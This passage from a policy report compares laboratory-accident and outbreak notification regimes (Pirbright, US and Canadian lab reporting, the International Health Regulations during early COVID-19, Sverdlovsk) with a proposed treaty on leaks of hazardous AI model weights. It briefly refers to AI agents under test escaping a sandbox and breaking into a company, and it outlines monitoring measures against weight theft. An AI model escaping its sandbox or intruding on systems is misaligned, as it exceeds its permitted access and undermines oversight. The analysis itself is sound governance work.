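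### Notice to other countries, and the cost

Governments must report foot-and-mouth disease to the World Organisation for Animal Health within 24 hours of confirming it. The UK announced the first case on the evening it was confirmed, and by 6 August the European Commission had restricted British exports of livestock and meat.

This was fast, but the 24 hours began when the sick cattle were diagnosed. By then the contaminated soil had been off the site for more than a week. No rule required Britain to tell anyone that a pipe carrying live virus was leaking.

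The disease returned in September, after the government had declared the outbreak over, and it reached eight farms in all. An official review by Iain Anderson in 2008 put the cost at £47 million for the government and about £100 million for the livestock industry. Most of the industry's loss came from measures to stop the disease, including an export ban and England-wide restrictions on moving animals. No herd abroad is known to have caught the virus, so no foreign government had a loss to claim for.

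### The farmers' claim

Fourteen livestock farmers sued the institute, Merial and the government. The seven whose animals were infected settled, according to FarmingUK. The other seven farmed as far away as Cumbria and Wales, and none of their cattle had been culled. They had lost money because they could not move or sell their animals normally, and they called the defendants "seriously culpable", as BBC News reported.

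The claimants relied on three parts of English law. Negligence requires the defendant to have owed the claimant a duty of care. Nuisance protects the use of land. The rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) makes people liable without proof of carelessness if they keep something dangerous on their land and it escapes.

The judge, Tugendhat (2009), dismissed all seven claims in *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health* on 31 March 2009. In his view, the farmers had no real prospect of showing that anyone owed them a duty to prevent purely economic loss, meaning loss that did not follow from damage to their own animals or land. In a note published by Mondaq (2009), a lawyer stresses the fear of "indeterminate liability", because if these farmers could recover, so could hauliers, butchers and anyone else whose business depended on livestock. The farmers' claims in nuisance and under *Rylands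 v Fletcher* also failed, since the virus had never reached their land.

The claims failed before trial, so proof of carelessness would not have changed the outcome. The result was predictable, because after a foot-and-mouth outbreak near Pirbright closed cattle markets in 1959, auctioneers sued the institute's predecessor and lost in 1965 for much the same reason.

Precautions would also account for much of the cost of a leaked model. Hugging Face's precautions in July 2026 covered far more than the secrets it knew the agents had taken. If a government warned that somebody had stolen a model good at breaking into hospital networks, every hospital might have to check its network, including the great majority that the thief never attacked. Under the reasoning in *Pride*, those hospitals would recover nothing. To compensate them, an agreement would have to list the cost of reasonable precautions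 as a loss, and probably cap it to avoid the unlimited claims that worried the court.

### Counting accidents before anyone is ill

The accidents in Beijing and at Pirbright were discovered because a person or an animal fell ill. Most laboratory accidents cause no illness, but a few countries require laboratories to report them anyway.

In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the health and agriculture departments, regulates a list of dangerous germs and toxins that includes anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. Laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release. A loss is a failure to account for material. A release is any exposure of a worker or any escape from the innermost barrier, such as a safety cabinet, so a needle prick counts even if the germ never leaves the room. Laboratories must submit a full report within seven calendar days, according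 to the program's *FAQ*, and must report a missing vial even if they later find it.

The number of reported releases has risen quickly, from 158 in 2020, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021), to 273 in 2024. The two most recent annual reports from the Federal Select Agent Program show where the latest increase came from:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases reported by registered laboratories | 87 | 83 |
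| Releases reported by unregistered laboratories | 128 | 190 |
| People who received medical checks or treatment | 764 | 945 |
| Workers who fell ill | 1 | 0 |
| Losses | 8 | 9 |
| Thefts | 0 | 0 |

Registered laboratories, the nearest equivalent of permitted facilities, reported slightly fewer releases in 2024 than the year before. The overall increase in releases came entirely from unregistered laboratories, typically hospital laboratories that open a patient's sample without knowing what is in it. Most losses in 2024 were record-keeping errors, such as a vial that someone had used up without updating the inventory.

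These figures let officials see weak practices long before they cause an outbreak. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories reported 639 releases and 11 infections, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. A regulator that counted only infections would have had fewer than two cases a year to learn from. A rule like California's on stolen model weights, which applies only after an injury or death, would have covered none of the 273 releases in 2024.

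Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist in Chicago, died in 2009 of plague he caught in his laboratory. The program says that no laboratory worker has died from regulated work since it began in 2003, but it doesn't count his death because the rules exempted the weakened strain he was working with as harmless. He had an undiagnosed condition that probably made him vulnerable to it.

Canada's system covers a much wider range of germs, including common ones. Licensed laboratories must report incidents to the federal public health agency without delay. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) records 185 incident reports in 2024. Officials confirmed 71 exposures, which affected 132 people and led to one confirmed infection and two suspected ones. Laboratories also file a follow-up report on causes, and 62 percent of the confirmed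 exposures involved human error or shortcuts. The median report arrived five days after the incident, which was the fastest since 2020 but still slow given the duty to report without delay.

*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) found that Canadian laboratories had filed more reports in 2023 (207) but had fewer confirmed exposures (63). Tran and colleagues suggest that part of the recent rise in exposures may be due to staff knowing the reporting system better. A rising count can therefore reflect better reporting, and a government that punished its laboratories for it would soon receive fewer reports.

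### How much goes unreported

Most countries have no such system, so anyone who wants a worldwide picture has to collect published accounts. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) collected them for *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, a review that appeared in *The Lancet Microbe* in 2024. They searched a database of medical papers and three collections of biosafety reports for accounts in English, Chinese and German. Two of the researchers searched separately and compared results, and a third checked the data.

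Researchers found 309 laboratory infections, eight of them fatal, and attributed 69 percent to mistakes in procedure. Half of the infections involved one kind of salmonella, largely because of an outbreak in American teaching and clinical laboratories. The researchers also found 16 escapes, including those in Beijing and at Pirbright. Twelve got beyond the laboratory's outer barrier. The largest by far began in 2019 at a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, where expired disinfectant led to 10,528 infections with brucellosis, a disease people usually catch from livestock.

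Of the 309 infections, 238 occurred in the United States and 11 in China. The gap is probably due more to differences in publication than in safety, since American laboratories are unlikely to be twenty times as dangerous as Chinese ones. Blacksell and colleagues warn that their figures may include only a small fraction of all infections.

Canadian data provide a rough check on the review, which found three laboratory infections in the country in more than two decades. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,058 people affected by exposures between 2016 and 2024, of whom 3.4 percent, or about 36, became infected. Compulsory reporting identified roughly twelve times as many infections in less than half the time, although the periods overlap only in part and the definitions may differ.

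Compulsory reporting systems also miss cases. Tran and colleagues accept that Canadian laboratories may under-report but say nobody can estimate by how much. An infected worker may think the illness came from a restaurant meal or a sick child, and a worker who pricks a finger and stays well may tell no one.

A newer review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, extends the period to 2024 and finds 712 infections, more than twice as many. Three more years can hardly explain that increase, so these totals probably depend heavily on where researchers look.

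### Whether no-blame reporting helps

One way to get more reports is to promise not to punish people for their own mistakes if they report them. The best evidence that this works comes from aviation. Danish air traffic controllers used to file about 15 reports a year on dangerous incidents, partly because they could be prosecuted for what they admitted. A 2001 law made reporting confidential and free of punishment, and they filed more than 900 reports in its first year.

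The same law made it an offence not to report, so the promise of immunity may not fully explain the rise in reports. That rise also does not prove that flying became safer. There is even less evidence from biology laboratories, and no good study seems to have compared laboratories with and without such a promise.

Confidentiality alone does not appear to be enough to get people to report problems. American officials run two confidential systems for anyone to report unsafe work with the listed germs, and together these have received no more than five reports a year since 2015. Part of the reason may be that officials mostly invite people to use them to report on others. Before reporting their own accident, such as a dropped flask, technicians need to know what will happen to them.

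Regulators can also penalize a failure to report more heavily than an accident. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis in a laboratory, and the university did not report it for about a year. Officials then suspended all the university's work with listed pathogens, and it later paid a $1 million fine. They suspended no laboratory in 2024, when laboratories reported 273 releases. A laboratory manager who compares these cases will probably conclude that reporting a release is safer than concealing it.

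Immunity for people who report their mistakes has to have limits. The American reporting system for pilots, which NASA has run since 1976, protects people who report unintentional violations within ten days, but it does not cover crimes or accidents. A permitted facility could apply the same limits, so that an engineer who admitted leaving a storage server open overnight would keep the job, but one who sold the weights would be prosecuted. A government that declines to punish its own staff can still owe other countries notice and compensation.

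### What a copied file does not show

A permitted facility could copy most of these rules. It could report a model's weights as released once they reached any unapproved machine, even one in the same building, and as lost once it could not account for a copy. It would also report an agent that got past a sandbox barrier without doing harm, just as a laboratory reports a needle prick.

The rules work less well for detecting theft. An inventory can reveal a missing vial, but it cannot reveal that someone has copied a model's weights, because the original file stays in place and the count of approved copies remains correct. A skilled biologist could also evade an inventory by taking a drop from a vial and growing more, but copying weights requires no such skill and produces an exact duplicate.

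Biology also has a late warning that AI lacks, because an infected worker usually develops a fever even if every safeguard fails. The warning was slow in Beijing, where two workers recovered before anyone suspected SARS, but illness eventually exposed the leak, and months later antibodies in their blood still showed that they had been infected. A stolen model causes no symptoms in the laboratory it came from, so the first visible sign of the theft may be a crime in another country.

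A facility would have to create its own ways of detecting a leak. It could log every access to the weights in records that the people with access cannot alter, limit how much data can leave, and watermark each copy. Inspectors could test the alarms by trying to remove a harmless file the same size as the weights. If the logs showed a large transfer that nobody could explain, the facility would have to report it immediately, as a laboratory reports a needle prick without waiting to see whether the worker falls ill.

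## The International Health Regulations and the first weeks of COVID-19

Laboratory reports of this kind go to a country's own regulator. For warnings between governments, the most widely accepted model is the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country. WHO's members rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS epidemic, and the revision took effect in 2007. If SARS infected a laboratory worker today, as it did in Beijing in 2004, the government would have to tell WHO within 24 hours of assessing the case. The hardest test of this duty came at the start of COVID-19, when WHO learned of the outbreak from the internet before China reported it.

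### From a hospital ward to WHO

The procedure starts locally. Each state must be able to detect unusual illness and pass reports up to national officials, who must be able to assess urgent ones within 48 hours. For the assessment they use Annex 2, a flow chart in WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*. States must always notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new subtype of human influenza. For other events, officials answer four questions:

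1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A state must notify if it answers yes to two of the questions. Under the guidance attached to the chart, an event can be serious even if few or no people have fallen ill, and infected health workers are a warning sign. For the fourth question, the state considers whether foreign officials or journalists have requested information.

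Article 6 gives the state 24 hours from the assessment to notify WHO through its national focal point, an office that must be reachable at all times. The state must then keep sending timely and accurate information, including laboratory results where possible. The deadline runs from the assessment, not from the first patient, so a slow assessment postpones it. Under Britain's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the 24 hours for a listed disease begin when a laboratory confirms the case, and the focal point seeks the health ministry's approval before notifying WHO. The focal point may discuss a strongly suspected case with WHO earlier.

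Article 7 requires states to share all relevant information about unexpected or unusual events that might become international emergencies, "irrespective of origin or source". On its face, this duty covers laboratory accidents. When the United States accepted the Regulations, it declared that it understood the duty to cover accidental and deliberate releases of biological, chemical and radioactive material. Iran objected that most governments had refused to write this interpretation into the text, but the text does not exempt such releases.

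### When WHO hears from somebody else

Article 9 allows WHO to use reports from sources other than the state concerned, such as newspapers or doctors, but WHO must consult that state and try to verify the report before acting on it. Other governments that find evidence of a risk from abroad, such as an infected traveller or contaminated goods, must tell WHO within 24 hours as far as practicable. An agreement on AI could similarly require governments to report any stolen model they find on a server in their territory.

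Once WHO asks for verification, Article 10 gives the state 24 hours to reply and supply whatever public health information it has. A breach of this duty is easier to prove than a late notification under Article 6, because WHO knows when it sent the request, while only the state knows when it finished its assessment.

Under Article 11, WHO generally does not share a state's notification with other governments until it declares an emergency, confirms international spread or finds that one of a few other conditions applies. This confidentiality encourages early reports, because a government can consult WHO without immediately losing its tourists and export markets. It would suit a leak of model weights less well, because weights can cross a border within hours, while an epidemic usually takes days or weeks.

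### No admission and no penalty

A state does not admit fault by notifying WHO. Under Article 6, it is asked to report case numbers, laboratory results and the source of the risk, but not whether anybody was careless. A natural outbreak triggers the same duty as a laboratory accident. The facts in a notice could still help another government build a case later.

The Regulations also set no penalty for a state that fails to notify WHO. Under Article 56, governments are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation. They can agree to refer a dispute to WHO's director-general, and they can accept compulsory arbitration in advance. A state that fails to notify is still responsible for breaching an international obligation, but an injured state has to find a court or tribunal that can hear its claim.

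In practice, states that report outbreaks tend to suffer most. Britain quickly lost exports after it promptly reported foot-and-mouth disease in 2007. A government that hosts a permitted facility might expect similar treatment if it reported a leak. Other countries might, for example, stop buying from the company involved.

### The four questions applied to a leaked model

The four questions identify most serious outbreaks but also raise many false alarms. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012), an investigator applied them to 175 past disease events, using only the information available when each occurred. Three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The questions would have flagged 44 of the 46 events the experts judged to be of international concern,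 and 80 of the other 129.

The investigator's answers matched the experts' judgement 96 percent of the time on questions about travel and trade restrictions and 81 percent on international spread, but only 58 percent on whether an event was unusual and 50 percent on whether it was serious. Edelstein and colleagues accepted the false alarms because missing a dangerous outbreak would be worse, but they warned that the burden would grow if states used the chart more often.

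An agreement on hazardous research models could adapt the questions, with restrictions on AI services or on the laboratory's business taking the place of travel and trade restrictions. The answers below are for three imagined events:

| Question | Theft of a leading model without safeguards | Theft of a small model with a planted coding flaw | Agents under test break into a company in the same country |
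|---|---|---|---|
| Could it cause serious harm? | Yes | Probably not | Unclear until somebody has read the logs |
| Is it unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes | Yes in July 2026, less clearly by September |
| Could it reach other countries? | Yes | Yes | Unclear, because the agents might move on |
| Might other governments impose restrictions? | Probably | No | Unclear |
| Must the state notify? | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

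The rule works for the first theft, but it also requires notice of the second, which is much less serious. It leaves officials unsure whether an attack like the one on Hugging Face requires notice.

The seriousness of an event would be at least as hard to judge for AI as for disease. Experts disagreed about how dangerous the LLaMA leak was, and testers may not have found everything a research model can do. Drafters would need to keep the principle that an event can be serious before anybody is hurt, or they would repeat the weakness of California's law on stolen weights.

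Whether an event is unusual depends on how often similar ones have happened. By September 2026, so many laboratories had disclosed outside action that an official could have argued that one more case was not unusual. If governments accepted that argument, they would send fewer warnings as accidents became more common.

The question about international spread does little to distinguish one weight leak from another, because anyone in the world can download a file once it is online. If the police believe a thief has the only copy, the answer depends on whether they expect to catch the thief in time. The question about restrictions worked best in the study, but officials answer it partly by asking how other countries reacted to similar events, and there is almost no such history for AI.

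The list of diseases that states must always notify would transfer more easily to an agreement on research models. Officials who confirm a SARS case do not have to debate how serious it is before notifying it, and an agreement could set the same rule for a missing copy of any listed model. It could keep the four questions for outside action and for models that nobody had thought to list.

### What China reported, and when

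The origin of the virus that causes COVID-19 remains disputed, but the duty to notify is the same whether it came from an animal or a laboratory. Most of the dates below come from the US Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology updated in May 2020.

In late December 2019, hospitals in Wuhan identified patients with pneumonia of unknown cause and sent samples to commercial laboratories. Several laboratories told the hospitals that the samples pointed to a new coronavirus. On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about the cases, and internet users leaked them within minutes. That day Ai Fen, a hospital doctor, also shared a patient's test report that was positive for SARS.

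The Chinese news organisation Yicai reported on the notices the next morning. Less than three hours later, somebody posted a machine translation on ProMED, an American website that collects early reports of outbreaks, and WHO's headquarters saw it there. The same day, 31 December, the Wuhan commission reported 27 cases in its first public statement. WHO's office in China found a notice about the outbreak on the commission's website, according to Channels TV's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021).

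WHO formally asked China to verify the outbreak on 1 January 2020. China's government says it began regularly informing WHO on 3 January. That day, Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had passed the SARS result to former classmates. WHO announced on Twitter on 4 January that China had reported a cluster of pneumonia cases. In its formal statement on 5 January, WHO said its China office "was informed" of the cases on 31 December, but did not say by whom.

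The virus's genome took longer to reach WHO. Chinese state media say the Wuhan Institute of Virology sequenced it on 2 January. An article by experts from China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention indicates that the center had a sequence on 3 January, although the government's timelines give 7 January. WHO received the genome on 11 January, the day a team led by Yong-zhen Zhang in Shanghai posted its sequence online.

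On 20 January China confirmed that the virus was passing from person to person and had infected medical workers. It closed Wuhan's public transport three days later, and WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

### Was the notice late?

China reported COVID-19 much faster than it had reported the first SARS epidemic, when it waited more than two months. Whether it met the 24-hour deadline in Article 6 depends on when its assessment ended, which outsiders do not know. If national officials received Wuhan's report on 30 December, the full 48 hours for assessment and 24 hours for notification gave them until 2 January, and they would have been a day late. If they first heard on 31 December, they had until 3 January and may have been on time.

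A claimant would argue that China had to notify WHO earlier, by 31 December. Wuhan's health commission is part of the Chinese state under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles, and its urgent notices suggest that it knew by 30 December that the cases were unusual. The commission publicly announced the outbreak on 31 December, but that announcement was not a notice through the focal point. The Congressional Research Service concluded only that China "may not have proactively notified WHO".

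China has less room to argue that it complied with the request for verification. WHO made the request on 1 January, so a reply was due on 2 January. China says it began sending regular reports on 3 January. Unless it replied before then, it was in breach, though only by about a day. Michael Ryan, head of WHO's emergencies programme, later described the time limit as 24 to 48 hours, but Article 10 allows only 24.

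The delay in sharing the genome is a more serious complaint, because laboratories abroad needed the sequence to develop tests. Even by the government's dates, its scientists had the genome four days before WHO did, and by the scientists' own account they had it eight days before. China could reply that Article 6 requires laboratory results only "where possible" and that scientists needed time to check a new virus. However, four Chinese groups had reportedly sequenced it by 5 January and could have compared their results.

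### What the independent panel concluded

At the request of its member states, WHO set up an outside review, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former heads of government Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia. In the summary of its report, *COVID-19* (2021), the panel credits Wuhan's doctors with spotting the unusual cases quickly but calls the formal procedures for notification and for declaring an emergency "much too slow".

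The panel criticised governments and WHO as well as the rules. In its second report, quoted in MEAWW's *How did China and WHO fail to control Covid-19?*, it wrote that Chinese authorities could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January. According to PreventionWeb, the panel also found that WHO took too long to declare an emergency and that the world then lost the month of February. The panel had no power to decide whether any state had breached the Regulations.

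WHO knew about the outbreak for 30 days before it declared an emergency, and any lateness in China's first notice accounts for only a few of those days. A faster notice would have helped only if WHO and other governments had acted on it faster. For a leaked model, governments would need to agree in advance how to respond to a warning, such as which hosting companies to call and who may order a file taken down.

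Johnson Sirleaf asked for an alert system that would let WHO publish information immediately, according to Gulf News' *WHO should have declared COVID-19 emergency sooner*. Faster publication would give other countries more time, but a government that expects WHO to publish whatever it reports may delay reporting until it is certain.

### Attempts to hold China responsible

In April 2020 the Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank, argued that China had breached the Regulations and that the G7 countries could claim at least £3.2 trillion in compensation. No government is known to have taken China to an international court over late notice of the outbreak.

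The State of Missouri instead sued China, the Chinese Communist Party and several Chinese institutions in an American court, accusing them of concealing the outbreak and hoarding protective equipment. American law gives foreign states immunity from most lawsuits but makes an exception for commercial activity. In January 2024 a federal appeals court let only the hoarding claim continue, because the trade in masks is commercial. China did not take part, and in March 2025 the trial judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion by default. China has rejected the award, which gives other states no precedent on late notice.

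The first obstacle to a claim between states is jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented, and China has not accepted its general jurisdiction. Some lawyers suggested using Article 75 of WHO's constitution, which allows states to take unresolved disputes about the constitution to the Court. The claimant would have to show that late notice breached the constitution as well as the Regulations. In 2006 the Court refused to hear a case that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had brought against Rwanda partly under Article 75, because Congo had not shown that the two countries had a dispute about the constitution.

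Causation would be just as difficult to prove. Researchers at the University of Southampton estimated in 2020 that China would have had 66 percent fewer cases by the end of February if it had introduced its controls a week earlier. But they modelled earlier restrictions inside China, not an earlier message to WHO. A claimant would have to show what it would have done with a few extra days' warning, and China would respond that many governments did little in February.

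Most of the evidence is in China. Outsiders have relied on leaked notices, Chinese journalism and official timelines, which conflict even about when scientists sequenced the virus. A court could draw inferences, as in *Corfu Channel*, but a claimant would first need a court with jurisdiction.

A government that received late notice of a weight leak would face the same obstacles, and the decisive logs would be on a company's servers in another country. States could settle jurisdiction in the agreement. They could also attach a fixed consequence to late notice, such as suspending the facility's permit, so that nobody would have to prove what an earlier warning would have prevented.

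### The 2024 amendments

WHO's members adopted amendments to the Regulations by consensus on 1 June 2024, which took effect on 19 September 2025. The amendments kept the 24-hour deadline and the rule that two yes answers require notice. The flow chart now specifically lists clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause, which is what Wuhan's doctors saw in December 2019. This changes little, because the older chart in WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* (2008) already covered events of unknown cause.

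Two small changes of wording could matter more. Under WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), a state "may" keep WHO informed about an event it lacks the information to assess. Under the amended text, it "should" do so in a timely manner. The amendments also change "may" to "should" in the provision on WHO sharing what it knows with other governments when a state refuses its help and the danger is great enough. Both changes favour earlier warnings, but "should" is weaker than the "shall" of Article 6.

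The amendments also created a higher alert level, the pandemic emergency, but governments rejected a proposal for an early alert below the existing level. A new committee of all the parties will help states carry out the Regulations. The United States and the European Union had wanted stronger means of securing compliance, but the text describes the committee as "non-adversarial, non-punitive", and a state that fails to report an outbreak still faces no formal penalty.

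Amendments to the Regulations bind every party that does not reject them in time. Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven needed parliamentary approval first and were expected to withdraw their rejections once they had it. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have objected mainly to what they saw as interference with their sovereignty.

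The United States rejected the 2024 amendments on 18 July 2025, according to ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness* (2025), although it had proposed a broad set of amendments in 2022. According to WHO's *International Health Regulations* page, the amended text applies to 182 of 196 parties. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected an earlier change to the timetable for amendments, so the 2024 amendments were not due to take effect for them until September 2026.

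### After the American withdrawal

The United States went further and left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after giving notice. It had supplied nearly a fifth of WHO's funding. WHO has since cut staff, which may make it harder for it to notice reports like the ProMED post.

It is unclear whether the 2005 Regulations still bind the United States, because they do not address what happens when a member leaves WHO. One view is that they do, because the United States accepted them separately, and the Holy See and Liechtenstein are parties without being members. The opposing view is that WHO can make binding regulations only for its members, and that a country outside WHO must accept them anew. The first view seems better, since Article 64 allows a non-member to be a party to the Regulations and to withdraw from them separately. But if a dangerous virus escaped from an American laboratory, the United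 States could deny that it had to tell WHO, and a court would be unlikely to settle the matter in time.

The same uncertainty would be serious in an agreement on permitted facilities, because many of the laboratories most likely to hold hazardous research models are American. A state that left would still have the models on its territory. The agreement could require a state that leaves to keep giving notice of leaks for as long as its facilities keep any model they made or received while it was a party.

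## The Sverdlovsk anthrax release and the Biological Weapons Convention's yearly declarations

A duty to notify depends on a government's willingness to describe its accident truthfully. A government that was doing forbidden work when a germ escaped has a strong reason to lie, because an honest account would also reveal the work. The Soviet Union was in that position in 1979, when anthrax from a military laboratory killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Foreign governments suspected an accident within a year, but confirming it took more than a decade.

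### Thirteen years of denial

The Soviet Union had been a party to the Biological Weapons Convention since the treaty entered into force in 1975. Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons.

The first known victim fell ill on 4 April 1979, and laboratory tests confirmed anthrax a week later. Anthrax is a bacterial disease of grazing animals. People catch it from infected animals or meat, or by breathing in its spores, but not from one another. Officials in Sverdlovsk warned residents about uninspected meat, burned meat at roadblocks and vaccinated about 47,000 people. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records.

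Reports reached the Western press early in 1980. In March the United States asked for an explanation under Article V, which obliges parties to consult one another about problems with the treaty. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. On 24 March its news agency, Tass, published "A Germ of Lying", which accused the Americans of stirring up the arms race, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Soviet officials refused to discuss the details, arguing that an internal matter of public health fell outside Article V. The United States could have complained to the UN Security Council under Article VI, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

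In 1988 two Soviet doctors brought a fuller version of the Soviet account to the United States. They described 96 cases, 79 from eating infected meat and 17 through the skin, with 64 deaths. When Russian journalists began asking questions in 1990, officials at the military laboratory said they had been developing a better vaccine in 1979 and knew of no escape. In May 1992, a newspaper quoted Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". Yeltsin had run the Sverdlovsk region for the Communist Party in 1979. He gave no details, and a few months later the chairman of his own disarmament committee doubted that the infection had come from the laboratory. Most of this history comes from *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994), which settled where the anthrax came from.

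### Addresses, wind and sheep

The researchers visited the city in 1992 and 1993. Without the hospital records, they started from a list of 68 people who had died, which the Russian government had used to compensate families. They added information from gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with the families and friends of 43 of the dead and with survivors or their relatives. After removing three doubtful cases and adding an unidentified man, they counted 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

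Meselson and colleagues mapped where each victim had probably been during the day in the first week of April, because most were adults who went out to work and home addresses alone would have been misleading. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients, and mapped 60 of those patients to a strip about four kilometres long. The strip ran south from Compound 19, the military microbiology laboratory, to the city limit.

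The evidence for the date of the release came from five men who lived and worked elsewhere but had attended classes for army reservists at Compound 32, a base next to the laboratory. The classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April, and the men went home each evening. If they breathed in the spores at the base, the release could not have happened before that Monday.

Weather records from the city's airport narrowed the date further. The strip ran from north-northwest to south-southeast, and on 2 April the wind blew along it from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2 percent of the readings showed a wind from that direction. The first people fell ill on 4 April.

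Livestock also died of anthrax in six villages beyond the city, along the same downwind line and as far as 50 kilometres away. In Abramovo, the farthest, seven sheep and a cow died or had to be slaughtered, starting on 5 April. Tainted meat would not have sickened people and sheep along the path of one day's wind, and the autopsies also pointed to inhaled spores. The researchers found no documented anthrax diagnosis for two animals that a defender of the Soviet account could cite, one recorded as slaughtered on 28 March and the other as having died on 3 April.

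One Russian objection was that a release from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close to the laboratory. The researchers answered with a model of how a cloud spreads. The dose at the centre of the cloud falls by a factor of 40 between 300 metres and three kilometres downwind. But the cloud widens and reaches more people, so the total dose across its width falls only by a factor of four. They estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped.

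### The accident and the breach

Meselson and colleagues established where the anthrax came from and when it escaped, but wrote that it was still not known what the laboratory had been doing. The laboratory's activities matter because the Convention prohibits developing and producing biological weapons but has almost no provisions on accidents.

According to Office of Justice Programs' *Anthrax*, an abstract of Jeanne Guillemin's book about the investigation, the release itself violated the Convention. That reading is hard to reconcile with Article I, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. An accidental escape of spores is none of these acts. If the laboratory had been testing a vaccine, as its officials said, the same deaths would have resulted from permitted research, and the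 Soviet Union would not have breached Article I. The Convention's only express safety rule, in Article II, covers destroying old weapons or converting them to peaceful use.

The Soviet Union breached the Convention by running a weapons programme, and the accident was evidence of that breach. Another National Security Archive account, based on the papers of a Central Committee official, describes how the Soviet Union built a huge research organisation starting in the mid-1970s while denying that the programme existed. The programme was already unlawful before the release on 2 April 1979, and would have been just as unlawful without it. Because Compound 19 belonged to the army, nobody could have argued that its work was not the state's.

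The Soviet Union may have committed a second breach when it falsely told the United States that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak. Article V requires states to consult and co-operate, and a false explanation is hard to reconcile with that duty. But the article sets no deadline and gives no right to visit a site, so the Soviet Union could argue that it had complied by answering.

### What other governments could have concluded in 1980

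In 1980 foreign governments knew that many people had died of anthrax in a city with a military microbiology laboratory, and that anthrax had been common among animals in the region since before the 1917 revolution. American agencies correctly concluded that spores had escaped from the laboratory, but well-informed outsiders disagreed. Medvedev (1980), an exiled Soviet biochemist, questioned the theory of a military accident in *New Scientist*. He was willing to contradict the Soviet government, and four years earlier had revealed that it had hidden a nuclear waste explosion in 1957. Even in 1988, the members of Meselson's team who heard the Soviet doctors blame tainted meat found the explanation plausible, though they thought it needed more evidence.

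Proof of an escape would not have settled whether the laboratory was making weapons. Researchers who test an anthrax vaccine expose vaccinated animals to airborne spores, and an ordinary laboratory device can produce particles as fine as those in the team's model. A release of less than a gram is as consistent with vaccine testing as with weapons production. The bacterium's genome, sequenced from preserved autopsy tissue in 2016, was also little help, because the strain was close to natural ones and showed no sign of engineering.

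The evidence that would have distinguished a weapons plant from a vaccine laboratory was inside the compound: production quantities, drying machines and any munitions. Ken Alibek, a former senior official of the weapons programme, later said that the site dried spores for weapons and that workers had failed to replace a filter. Infection Control Today's *TGen-NAU Study Generates Soviet Anthrax Pathogen Genome* also attributes the accident to a faulty filter. Alibek was repeating what colleagues had told him, and he dated the accident to the last Friday in March, but the wind and the reservists' diaries point to the following Monday.

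The Soviet lie was evidence of a breach, but weaker evidence than it seems in retrospect. A government that had only been careless with vaccine research could have admitted the accident without admitting a breach, so the Soviet refusal to admit it was suspicious. However, the same government had also concealed the 1957 explosion in a nuclear waste tank, when no treaty forbade the work. In 1980 a fair-minded foreign ministry could have concluded that an escape was likely and that a weapons programme was possible, but it could not have proved either.

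The secrecy also caused deaths. Most of the people who died fell ill more than a week after they breathed in the spores, and antibiotics taken during that time can prevent the disease. The city's doctors were inspecting meat instead. If the army had told them on 2 April what had escaped and which way the wind was blowing, they could have treated the people in the strip.

### Six forms due by 15 April

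The dispute over Sverdlovsk was one reason the Convention's members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year. They called the exchange confidence-building measures and extended it in 1991, adding reports on defence programmes, laws, past programmes and vaccine plants. In 2011 they dropped form D, on contacts between scientists. *Confidence Building Measures*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists the six remaining forms. The last column below is written as if the forms had existed in 1979.

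| Form | What a state reports | What it might have shown about Sverdlovsk |
|---|---|---|
| A | Research laboratories and biological defence programmes | Vaccine research at Compound 19, or nothing |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | Deaths from anthrax, with meat as the suspected source |
| C | Its policy on publishing research | Little |
| E | Laws and regulations | Little |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | The weapons programme, if the state admitted it |
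| G | Vaccine plants | Nothing, unless the site made licensed vaccine |

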